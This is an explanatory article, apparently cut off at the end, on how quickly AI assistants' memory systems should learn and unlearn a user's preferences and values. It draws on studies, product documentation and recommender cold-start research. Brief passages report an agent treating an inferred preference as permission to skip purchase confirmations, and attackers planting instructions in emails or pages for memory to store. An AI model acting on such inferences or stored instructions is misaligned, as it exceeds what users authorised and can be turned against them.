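# How long a deployed AI assistant should take to learn an individual user's values

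## What is the assistant learning, and how is the time counted?

Personal alignment is how well an AI assistant's behaviour fits what one particular user wants and, on reflection, endorses. Developers usually train a language model for a broader group, by collecting many people's choices between answers and fitting one model to all of them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that such methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. An assistant that talks with one person for months could do better by keeping a user model, which is a stored or inferred picture of that person held in written notes, numbers or the language model's weights. Commercial assistants already do this through their memory features. Designers have to decide how quickly the assistant should learn, because it will treat a mood or a slip as a lasting value if the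 picture forms too quickly, and keep serving preferences the person has given up if the picture changes too slowly.

Ruth, an invented user, starts using an assistant in January. She mentions early on that she is a nurse and lives in Leeds. Later that month, after a bad shift, she tells the assistant to stop cushioning everything and be blunt. In March she becomes vegetarian. Throughout, she cares about not wasting money. She asks whether the kettle is worth repairing, which train is cheapest, and whether the supermarket's own brand is just as good.

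### Facts, style, tastes and values

Ruth's job and home town are facts. One plain statement is enough to learn a fact, and it goes out of date when her circumstances change, whatever she happens to want. Facts differ enormously in how long they last. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), which tests how language models retain and discard information about users, gives long-lived facts such as a profession a lifetime of 90 to 3,650 days, and gives today's lunch one to ten. (These are labels on generated examples, not measurements of people.)

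Ruth's request for bluntness concerns style, meaning how the assistant answers: length, tone, format, how technical to be. Every answer has a style, so the assistant constantly gets evidence about the user's preferences. Some designers discard this evidence anyway. The filtering rules in *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how stored memories affect the variety of a model's answers, exclude requests about tone, length and format, along with passing emotions and one-off tasks. That is too strict for a working assistant, since plenty of people always want short answers. But Ruth's wording doesn't show whether she wants bluntness for one evening or for good.

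Tastes are preferences about things in the world, such as food, music or holidays. Vegetarianism can look like a taste without being one. A user may avoid meat because she has gone off it, because a doctor advised it, or because she objects to how farmers treat animals. Her reason affects what the assistant should expect her to want when she next asks about leather boots.

If her reason is concern for animals, the assistant has found a value, a broader and more lasting standard that she endorses and that guides many of her preferences. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) draws a similar distinction, defining a value as what a person deems important and a preference as what the person selects over something else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that a value is a criterion for choice that is not merely instrumental. Ruth's price-watching meets that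 test only if she would still mind waste when she had money to spare. If she watches prices to pay off a debt, she will probably stop once it is paid.

### From what she does to what she values

An explicit signal is a statement or deliberate rating from Ruth, such as a correction or a thumbs-down. An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system guesses a preference, such as rephrasing a question or skipping an item. Explicit signals are scarce. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of personalised assistants that draws on more than a million social-media events. Only about 5% of those events were explicit signals, and nearly 64% were skips. Skips are hard to interpret because the user may dislike the post or just be busy.

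Conversation provides more feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real chats by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Most of it was negative: rephrasings, complaints and requests for something missing. They call all of this feedback implicit because nobody asked the user for a rating, though an outright correction is explicit in the ordinary sense. Praise was rare and also unreliable, since some users praised the model for fulfilling a request it should have refused.

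An assistant that read every signal correctly would know Ruth's preferences but would still have to infer her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences evidence about values but not a substitute for them. Suppose Ruth keeps choosing lentil curry, which is cheap, contains no meat and takes twenty minutes. A hundred lentil curries would not show which of those reasons matters to her, but one choice between a cheap chicken dish and an expensive mushroom one would start to. People also choose things they do not want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives the example of a guest who keeps eating from a bowl of snacks while hoping that the host will move it out of reach.

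People's values are only loosely connected to their everyday behavior. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people in Poland how often they did each of 209 everyday acts. They then compared the answers with the importance each person gave to 19 values. Most correlations between a value and a single act were weak. Combining the ten acts most closely tied to each value raised the average correlation to a still modest 0.32. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the ten acts and computed the correlation using the same data. A person who values kindness isn't kind on every occasion, and Skimina and colleagues explain part of this gap by distinguishing a value trait, which is what matters to a person in general, from a value state, which is what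 matters to them in one situation.

The same looseness shows up when a language model infers the values. Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties chat with a bot over several weeks, then had a model use only the chats to fill in a 57-item values questionnaire for each person. The model's scores matched the participants' own moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.58, and 64% of its answers came within one point on a six-point scale. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy at 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2, citing among other things a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. Another rated his country's security at 5, and the model gave him a 2 because he had never brought it up. An assistant that made the same errors with Ruth would infer from one bargain that she is thrifty, and would decide that she has no political values because she only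 asks about trains.

Asking people what they value helps, but people who give the same answer can mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. It found that 49% wanted truthfulness, but some meant sourced claims, some expert opinion and some a willingness to voice unpopular views.

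### A formula for choices that vary

The usual unit of data for learning preferences is the pairwise comparison: the user sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The standard model of such choices, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a score r and says that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores affects the choice. Say a short answer has a score of 1.5 for Ruth and a long one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability that she picks the short answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. She picks the short answer about 73 times in 100 and the long one the other 27, without changing her mind. Those 27 choices are noise, which is variation in what a user says or chooses that does not reflect a change in what the user wants. Drift is a change in the scores, such as when Ruth comes to want longer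 answers in May.

A user's choice of one long answer can have more than one explanation, and a longer record of choices may not show which is right. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, in three to five sessions each, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They scored each patient as a weighted sum of features such as years on the waiting list, so that the weights describe how a person decides. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Perhaps they were tired, in which case an assistant should ignore the change, or perhaps they had worked out what they thought mattered, in which case it should follow them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system cannot distinguish these explanations from choices alone and needs people's reasons as well.

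Weights of this kind bring the formula a step closer to values. A weight on price that is equally strong across kettles, trains and lunches is better evidence of thrift than any one purchase, but it doesn't show whether she endorses being thrifty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out that a single comparison doesn't reveal how strongly she prefers the winner; the formula recovers strength only from how often she makes the same choice.

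### Four ways of counting time

The time an assistant takes to learn a user's values can be counted in answers, conversations, calendar time or life events, and a system that is quick by one count can be slow by another. Two participants in the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues each had eight conversations, but one sent 249 messages in 9 days and the other sent 70 in 42 days.

When an assistant is learning lasting values, calendar time should usually count for more than the number of messages. We can treat each signal from Ruth as the sum of what she lastingly wants, her mood that day, and chance. Assume, for illustration, that mood and chance each have a variance of 1. Twenty signals from one evening share the same mood, so averaging them reduces only the chance error and leaves an error variance of 1 + 1/20 = 1.05. Averaging five signals from separate days over two months reduces both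 kinds of error, and the error variance is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40. Even a thousand signals from that one evening would leave the error variance above 1, while two signals from different days would bring it down to 1.

This result depends on mood having an effect. Without it, the twenty signals would be much better, at 0.05 against 0.20. But the five spread-out signals are better whenever the variance of mood is more than about a fifth of the variance of accidents, and people vary a lot from one occasion to the next. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites findings that most of the variation in momentary personality states lies within people rather than between them. The calculation also assumes that the moods are unrelated, which would be false for five consecutive days of a horrible week. That is a reason to want two months rather than five days.

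Existing systems mix these counts. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, uses a calendar rule for facts, based on whether they still hold a week later. For the user's own traits, it warns against small samples: "One action is not a habit, one emotion is not a personality". Jiang and colleagues count signals, giving an explicit event one point and an implicit event half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intent requires only 3. Their data cover 30 days per user, so a preference can qualify as lasting without evidence that it lasts longer than a month.

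Some changes depend on events rather than elapsed time. An interest in cruises ends with the cruise, whether that is in two weeks or ten months. Events can also provide evidence that waiting alone will not. If Ruth gets a large pay rise in June and still asks about repairing the kettle, that question is stronger evidence of thrift than the forty before it, because being short of money could have explained those equally well.

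### Three delays

The prediction delay is the time until the assistant can predict Ruth's choices better than it could from its prior, which is what it assumes about a user before hearing from them. When she says "I've gone vegetarian", the delay for food nearly disappears. Learning how thrifty she is may take months. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues, examining the answers a model gave on his behalf, remarked that "a month isn't enough". An assistant that predicts too early relies on thin evidence, such as a single kebab. This does little harm while the prediction stays inside the system, but later evidence then has to correct it. If the assistant waits too long, Ruth has to repeat herself in every conversation and gets answers meant for an average user.

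The action delay is the time until the assistant acts on the prediction. *HabitusMem* (2026) treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user's present state and has the assistant act to minimise expected loss. It follows that if acting correctly gains b and acting wrongly loses c, the assistant should act once its probability of being right exceeds c/(b + c). Listing vegetarian recipes first does about as much harm when wrong as good when right, so the threshold is about 50%. Buying a week's groceries without asking might do nine times as much harm when wrong as good when right, so the threshold would be 90%. The same user model could justify reordering the recipes in mid-March but not buying the groceries before May.

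If the assistant acts too early, it can treat a guess as a decision Ruth never made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, describes a liking for fast checkout that builds up over many turns until the assistant treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase. If it acts too late, it fails to use what it already knows, such as when it books a steakhouse for Ruth because she didn't mention this time that she is vegetarian. An assistant can be good at keeping up with a user's preferences and still be poor at deciding when to act. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the eight systems scored between 57% and 80% at answering suitably after a preference had changed, but no better than 13% at deciding whether to warn a user about a likely mistake. The second task also requires combining evidence from several apps, so not all of the gap is due to timing.

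The unlearning delay is the time until the assistant drops a prediction that has become false. It starts when Ruth changes, whether or not she says so. If she begins eating fish in September, the assistant could drop "vegetarian" too early or too late. If it does so in July, after she eats one sausage roll at a wedding, it starts suggesting meat she does not want and she has to explain herself again. If it waits too long, she gets menus without fish until Christmas. This delay can easily be the longest of the three, because an assistant that has stopped suggesting fish cannot see whether she would accept it. Her request for blunt answers in January may also have been out of date by the next morning, with nothing in that day's conversation to show the change.

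## How do today's assistants remember their users?

When Ruth tells her assistant to be blunt, the language model behind it doesn't change. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up the model, and chatting with it almost never alters them, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026). Separate software, called the memory system, writes and stores notes about Ruth and sends some of them to the model with her next message. Those notes are the user model, and how fast the assistant learns depends mostly on how the memory system handles them.

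### One remark, five steps

Suppose Ruth's January request reads "Stop cushioning everything, just be blunt", and that she types it after ten minutes of describing her shift.

The first step is extraction. Software, often a language model, reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. It might write "Prefers blunt answers", which turns what Ruth asked for in one conversation into a general description of her and leaves out the shift. Extraction can also attach a preference to the wrong person. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system infers that the user is no longer allergic.

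The system may then store this information as a structured profile, conversation summaries, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. The format matters less here than whether the system also stores the date and a link to the January conversation, so that it can check the note against its source. Without these, it can't determine whether "Prefers blunt answers" is based on one evening or fifty.

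The third step is merging new notes with old ones. If a user moves from Delhi to Chicago, the system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi, but it may be useful to keep a note that the user once lived there. In Ruth's case, the system might combine two notes into "Ruth is a nurse who values directness", which turns a request about style into a value. The system could also correct the mistake at this step by detecting that she never asked for bluntness again, but she may not have asked because the assistant was already being blunt.

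When Ruth sends a new message, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant. A note about gluten comes up when a user asks about dinner, whereas a note about tone is relevant to every message. The application then inserts the retrieved notes into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt now contains "Prefers blunt answers" beside a question about a worrying mole, with no sign that the note came from one bad evening. If Ruth starts five conversations a week, that note will have affected more than a hundred of them by the end of June.

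None of these steps requires the user to mention something twice. By contrast, the rule Jiang and colleagues use in their test would require twenty explicit signals before counting a preference as lasting. A designer could add a milder rule by marking the note as provisional when the system extracts it, or by having retrieval ignore notes about style that are based on a single day's evidence.

### How soon a remark takes effect

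ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in 2024, kept a list of "saved memories". The assistant wrote them during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new architecture in June 2026, describes a background process that reads across many past chats and writes an up-to-date picture of the user. An early version had supplemented saved memories since April 2025. The new process picks up things a user mentions in passing, even if the user doesn't ask the assistant to remember them.

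One of OpenAI's stated aims is "You tell ChatGPT something once, and it remembers that information". Remembering after one mention is right for a user's job and home town, but risky for a request she makes on a bad evening. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, specifies how often dreaming runs or how many times a user must mention something before it counts as a preference.

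Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's published test results, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts about users rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% with the new system. OpenAI's other two tests check whether ChatGPT follows preferences that users have described and whether it allows for the passage of time. A system could do well on all three tests and still give Ruth blunt answers for a year because of one evening.

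Claude's memory has become faster too. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude now saves topics during a chat and has them ready for the next one. The older version, which some organisations still use, rewrote a summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's example is a deadline that has moved, where a day's delay is only a nuisance. The old delay wouldn't have protected Ruth much either, because everything she typed that evening came from the same mood. Anthropic lists "communication preferences" among the things Claude remembers, but does not explain there how much evidence Claude needs before saving one.

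Claude does not remember some subjects, including health, religious beliefs and politics, unless the user opts in. This protects privacy, but by default Claude does not store some of the values behind many of a person's preferences. If Ruth gave up meat on a doctor's advice or for religious reasons, Claude might remember her diet but not the reason, or neither. Even a gluten allergy counts as sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses remembering one for meal planning as its example of what a user gains by opting in.

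Google's Gemini learns from past chats by default, as the company noted in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* when it extended the feature to Canada. It also draws on connected apps. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, reports that the summary of a user's memories may be sparse when memory is first switched on and grows over days of use. That account gives no threshold for adding any one belief about the user.

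### Do memories expire?

ChatGPT's saved memories last until the user deletes them, while OpenAI says the details it draws from past chats can change. Dreaming also updates memories as time passes. For example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that they went in July 2026, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near their home.

This works well for the Singapore memory because it includes an end date, but the memories of Ruth's vegetarianism and her wish for bluntness have none. The background process could in principle revise those too, for example if it found in later chats that she had started asking for fish recipes. OpenAI gives no example of a preference fading because the user stopped showing it, and doesn't say how long it keeps one that nothing contradicts. Anthropic likewise gives no expiry date for Claude's entries.

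An assistant can keep a memory after the evidence for it has been deleted. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can build memories from the pages a user visits. OpenAI deletes the page contents as soon as the system has summarised them, and the summaries within seven days, but the memories built from them can remain. This is good for privacy, but if Atlas infers from a week of reading about mortgages that the user plans to buy a house, it can't later check that inference against what the user was reading. Claude's memory entries also remain after the chats that produced them are deleted. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a chat also removed it from the summary.

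### What the user can see and remove

All three products now show users a version of what they have stored. Claude lists its memories by topic, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. Gemini's Memory summary, which Google began rolling out in November 2026, sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests. According to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026), users can edit the summary and view its change history. The official release covers adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge and Ellis found it working on free accounts elsewhere.

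ChatGPT's summary is high-level, and OpenAI warns that it may leave things out. A list of the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer can also appear under it, though this list may be incomplete too. The sources are still valuable because they show a belief about the user when it affects an answer. Ruth is unlikely to open a settings page to look for a mistake she doesn't know about, but she might well notice a curt reply and check its sources.

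Removing a belief is harder than finding it. The controls in this table come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and from a test in which Ellis asked Gemini to forget two cats.

| Control | What it does | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original chat, file or email |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Removes the chat | Any separate saved memory from it |
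| ChatGPT: turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Claude: delete a chat | Removes the chat | Memory entries from it |
| Claude: pause memory | Stops Claude using or adding memories | All existing entries |
| Claude: reset memory | Permanently deletes every entry | No memory entries |
| Gemini: ask it to remove a fact | Removes the fact | A trace that the user made a change on that subject |

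A memory deleted from ChatGPT could come back. If a user turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats that remain. To remove the January note for good, Ruth might have to delete the conversation about her shift, which she may want to keep. Correcting the note is probably better than deleting it, because "I only wanted that for one evening" gives the system new evidence, whereas after a deletion it could make the same inference from the same chat.

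Someone who knows she is in an unusual mood can also use ChatGPT's temporary chats or Claude's incognito chats, which don't create memories. But to use one, Ruth would have to think about her user model at the end of an awful shift.

Some users also have legal rights over what an assistant remembers about them. Loomba and Leong point out that the European Union's data protection regulation requires personal information to be accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected. California's privacy law expressly counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a system's conclusions about a user can fall under the same rules as the user's own statements.

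### Memory in assistants that act

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through the user's accounts, so a mistaken belief about the user can lead to an unwanted email or purchase as well as a bad answer. Claude's task agent, Cowork, shares one memory with chat when it runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and the shared memory already includes who the manager is and how she likes updates written.

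A note that helps an assistant shorten its replies to Ruth can mislead an agent acting for her. "Prefers blunt answers" is a poor reason to send her ward manager a blunt message, since she only asked for bluntness in the replies she receives. Plain-language notes like this also don't include a probability, so an agent that should act only when it is 90% sure can't check them against that threshold.

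Information also flows the other way, from tasks into chat. Suppose Ruth has the agent book a steakhouse for a colleague's leaving dinner. The memory system has to attribute the choice to the colleague's taste rather than Ruth's, the same problem as in the sponge-cake example. An agent that reads emails and web pages also processes a lot of text by other people, and Loomba and Leong warn that attackers have an incentive to plant instructions there for the system to store.

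### Instructions that the user writes

A standing instruction skips most of the pipeline because the user writes it directly. In ChatGPT, these are called custom instructions, and they tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond. Gemini lets users save lines such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In September 2026, Google extended a similar feature from Docs to Gmail, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Chat (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*).

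These instructions take effect at once, because the system has nothing to infer, and they carry the user's own authority. Ruth can write "I'd rather repair things than replace them, even when I can afford new ones", and the assistant learns from that one sentence that thrift is one of her values and not a response to being short of money.

But an instruction can be as hasty as any other remark. If Ruth had written "Always be blunt" in her settings that January evening, the assistant would have been right to obey it the next morning and had little reason to doubt it in June. People also write down only what occurs to them, and then have to remember where they wrote it. According to *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*, Google keeps the instructions for Workspace separate from those for the Gemini app, so a user who changes their mind may have to update both.

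Memory and instructions can disagree. On a help page, OpenAI lists custom instructions among the sources that ChatGPT's memory can use, but does not state there which should prevail when recent chats conflict with them. The sensible default is to follow the instruction and ask the user if the contrary evidence keeps growing. If Ruth's settings call for vegetarian recipes but she has asked how to cook salmon four weeks in a row, the assistant could settle the matter by asking once whether she still wants only vegetarian recipes.

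### Starting with another assistant's notes

Changing assistants used to mean a cold start, the period in which a system has little or no data about a new user. Importing memories from the old assistant shortens that period to minutes. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible and with the date each was saved if available. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries. Google offers much the same procedure, and Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, promises that the details will be ready for the user's next chat.

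So Ruth could switch in November, and by lunchtime the new assistant would have what the old one took ten months to infer. That would include the fact that she is a nurse in Leeds and the old assistant's inference that she prefers blunt answers. If she had started eating fish in September and the old assistant hadn't updated its record, the new one would copy that mistake too.

Import can make such errors harder to detect. The new assistant receives the conclusion without the conversation behind it, so it can't see the bad shift. Any date on the note records when the old system saved it, not when Ruth last showed the preference, so a January remark might carry an October date if a background process rewrote the note in October. And since Ruth pastes the text in herself, the new system could mistake the old one's guesses for her own statements. In Google's launch demonstration, the pasted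 text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories. Gaertner (2026) observes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that software, not a person, assembled this text from asides across months of chats.

Gemini can also import the chats themselves. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* allows files of up to 5 GB and warns that importing may take up to a day. The new assistant could then read the January conversation for itself and take the shift into account. But if Ruth imports both her chats and the old assistant's notes, the same remark will appear twice, and a system that counts mentions could mistake the copy for confirmation.

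Imported notes are better used as a prior. They can guide the assistant in its first weeks, but what Ruth tells it directly should count for more, and a note about her tastes or style should lose weight if nothing she does supports it. She can help by checking the notes as they arrive, since reading the whole list may let her quickly spot an error she would never have looked for. Anthropic lets users review the imported entries and offers a button that asks Claude what it has just learned.

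## What did recommender systems find out about new users?

Someone who has never used an assistant has no old notes to import. Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news, have the same problem with every new customer, called a cold start. Their designers have spent more than twenty years measuring how much a system must learn about a person before its suggestions are useful.

### Predicting one person from many

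Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people liked. Suppose Ruth joins a film site and gives three films five stars. The system finds other users who loved the same three and recommends what else they rated highly. It needs no information about what the films are about. User-user methods compare people in this way, while item-item methods treat two films as similar if the same people gave them similar ratings. Matrix factorisation describes every user and every film with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match.

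Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, writes the factorisation method's prediction as

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how generously this user rates compared with other people, and b_i is how well this film is rated compared with other films. The last term measures the match between the film's numbers, q_i, and the user's, p_u. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above that, and a user called Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average user. Without the match term, Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

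If Joe has rated nothing, the system has no data for estimating b_u or p_u, so it leaves both at zero. Its prediction is then μ + b_i, which is 4.2 stars for *Titanic*, and every other new user gets the same prediction.

### What most people like

Designers can simply show newcomers whatever is popular or highly rated, which is a surprisingly strong prior. Kluver and Konstan (2014), in *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, took a million ratings from the film site MovieLens, hid all but 1 to 19 of each test user's ratings, and compared three algorithms with simple averages. Matrix factorisation needed four ratings to predict more accurately than an average adjusted for how generously the user rates. The user-user method needed nine, and the item-item method was still less accurate with 19. *Recommending for New Users Is Surprisingly Difficult*, by GroupLens, the research group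 that runs MovieLens, adds that the item-item method needed 13 ratings to beat even the unadjusted average.

A version of Koren's model with no match term predicted Netflix ratings almost as well as Netflix's own recommender. It used only averages and rating habits, which it let change over time. Its root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 0.9555 stars, compared with 0.9514 for Netflix's recommender. But averages mostly reflect the majority's tastes, so a site that recommends the most popular recipes will keep offering Ruth meat until it learns something about her.

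### Questions at sign-up

A recommender system can learn about a new user by asking questions. In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues compared ways of choosing which films to ask new users about on MovieLens, which at the time showed newcomers pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. They point out that asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream reveals little, because nearly everyone does, and asking whether someone liked Burkina Faso is no better, because few people have been there.

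Entropy measures how much an answer would reveal. If a share p of people would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A film that splits viewers evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that 95% of viewers like has an entropy of 0.29 bits. But a new user can only rate a film they have seen. If 2% of new users have seen the divisive film and 60% have seen the popular one, multiplying entropy by the chance of getting an answer gives 0.02 bits for the divisive film and 0.17 for the popular one, so the site should ask about the popular one. When Rashid and colleagues ran a pilot that chose films by entropy alone, two people each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

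They then tried four methods on 351 people who joined over ten days.

| How the site chose films to ask about | New users | Gave up | Average pages seen by those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 91 | 10 (11%) | 1.9 |
| Similar to films the user had already rated | 92 | 10 (11%) | 2.3 |
| Popularity (on a log scale) times entropy | 92 | 13 (14%) | 4.0 |
| Mostly random | 76 | 16 (21%) | 7.0 |

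More people left when the questionnaire was longer, though the numbers are small, and the last group had declined to take part in the experiment and may have been less patient anyway. MovieLens later required 15 ratings. According to GroupLens' *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems*, this took more than five minutes and put some people off before they reached the home page.

Collecting more ratings didn't always improve predictions. In a simulation with past users, asking about similar films produced about 57 ratings per person, yet the predictions were roughly as bad as those from eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the system kept asking *Star Trek* fans about other *Star Trek* titles. They recommend including a few random items so that the system learns about the rest of a person's taste.

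Later designs let each answer determine the next question. *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes a tree in which "like", "dislike" and "unknown" each lead to a question about a different film. The system then predicts the new user's ratings from those of past users who gave the same answers. More than 80% of users may answer "unknown" at any step, so Sun and colleagues put up to four films on a screen. In their timing study of 76 people, a screen with one like-or-dislike question took 4.4 seconds and a screen with four took 10.4 seconds. Trees with one question per screen stopped improving after six or seven questions, because by then too few past users had given the same answers.

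It is less clear whether such interviews help real people. *Active learning algorithm for alleviating the user cold start problem* (De Pessemier, Willems and Martens, 2025) compared a tree of this kind with asking about popular items. On MovieLens data, after three likes from each simulated user, 49% of recommendations were relevant with the tree and 32% without it. On much sparser data about cultural events in Flanders, the popular items did slightly better. A live test with 50 people found 52% against 49%, too small a difference to show that either method was better. De Pessemier and colleagues think the problem was that real users often had to judge events they knew only from a description.

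### Borrowing from other users

A site can also assume that a new user shares the tastes of a group of existing users. Instead of asking new users to rate 15 films, MovieLens had them choose among groups of films, then gave each one the typical ratings of experienced users who preferred the same groups. GroupLens found that choosing groups took new users less than half as long and that they judged their first recommendations more useful. Predicted ratings were slightly less accurate, because choosing a group doesn't show how generously someone rates.

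Small groups give unreliable averages, so the system has to decide how far to trust them. The tree on which De Pessemier and colleagues built theirs blends each group with the wider group it came from:

prediction = (sum of the group's ratings + λ × the wider group's prediction) / (number of ratings + λ)

They set λ to 200. If 50 people in a small group give a film 4.5 stars on average and the wider group's prediction is 3.5, the result is (225 + 700)/250 = 3.7 stars. The 50 ratings move the prediction only a fifth of the way from 3.5 to 4.5, and 200 ratings would move it halfway.

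Meta-learning trains a system to learn quickly from little data, using each past user as a practice case. The system adapts to a handful of that user's ratings, predicts the rest, and then adjusts its starting point so that the same few ratings would have led to better predictions. After thousands of practice cases, a few ratings from a new user can improve its predictions a lot. De Pessemier and colleagues suggest combining meta-learning with sign-up questions, but they have not tested the combination.

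### Trying things out

Bandit methods learn while they serve the user. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Suppose a site has shown Ruth ten comedies, of which she liked six, and two documentaries, of which she liked one. Two documentaries are too few to show which she prefers. If the system started with no information about how often she would like either, the probability that she prefers documentaries is 38%. A bandit method called Thompson sampling would therefore choose a documentary next 38% of the time. After a hundred of each, with 60 comedies and 50 documentaries liked, that share would drop to about 8%.

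This avoids a long questionnaire, but it means recommending some films she won't enjoy. The system can also detect changes in her taste, unlike the assistant that stopped suggesting fish and so couldn't learn that Ruth had started eating it. In this simple form, though, the method assumes that tastes stay the same. It experiments less as it gathers evidence, so it would be slow to detect the change if she went off comedies in her third year.

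### Where the curve flattens

Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin (2012), in *User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation*, measured how recommendations improved as the number of ratings per user rose from 5 to 40. They mixed a film that a user had given five stars with 1,000 films the user hadn't rated, and checked whether an algorithm placed it in the top five. For their best algorithm, the success rate after l ratings followed the curve 0.228 × (1 − e^(−0.1275 l)), or about 11% after five ratings, 16% after ten, 21% after twenty and 23% after forty. The first ten ratings bring 72% of the possible improvement, and going from twenty to forty brings only 7%. The other two algorithms reached 80% of their maximum after 7 and 13 ratings.

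Cremonesi and colleagues also asked 900 people to rate 5, 10 or 20 films and then judge the recommendations. People found the recommendations most relevant after rating 10 films. The drop at 20 is odd because accuracy in the simulation was still rising, and they attributed the drop to the effort of rating. Overall satisfaction barely changed with the number of films rated.

More recent work found similar numbers for other products. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, tested four algorithms on data about films, beer, creative portfolios and beauty products. Recommendations improved only slightly after a user's first 4 to 12 interactions, depending on the data and the algorithm. The one algorithm that used the order of a person's choices needed the longest histories.

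The curve can flatten while the system still predicts a user's tastes poorly. In the simulation by Cremonesi and colleagues, even the best algorithm at its peak missed the five-star film more than three times in four. Two of their three algorithms also got no better at leaving out films that users had given one star. Some error will always remain because people don't rate the same film consistently. The "new users" in these simulations are also mostly established users with their ratings hidden. The MovieLens data that Kluver and Konstan used includes nobody with fewer than 20 ratings, and Rashid and colleagues kept only people with at least 200 for their simulation. The data therefore leave out people who gave up after a few ratings, perhaps because the recommendations were poor.

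### Starting with a language model

A language model can use knowledge from its training text to guess that someone who loves one slow Swedish drama may like another, even if no ratings link the two. The survey *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) treats this "world knowledge" as the latest source of help for new users, after item descriptions, networks of related users and items, and data from other domains.

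In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models a user's past reviews and other people's reviews of a product, then asked them to predict the user's rating of it. The models generally did better than conventional deep-learning recommenders, particularly when ratings were sparse or the user was new.

When Tan and colleagues removed the written reviews or shuffled them across users and products, accuracy didn't consistently fall. The ratings apparently carried most of the useful information. This is a little discouraging for assistants, which have plenty of a user's words but few ratings, although predicting a star rating is a much narrower task than predicting a good answer.

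A written profile may not be enough either. *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* (Kusano, 2025) tested systems that had only a description of the user, on one film dataset and two job datasets. Keyword search put 31.5% of the relevant items in its top ten on average. An embedding model built on a language model reached 34.0%, but three other embedding models did worse than keyword search.

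### Koren's model of changing tastes

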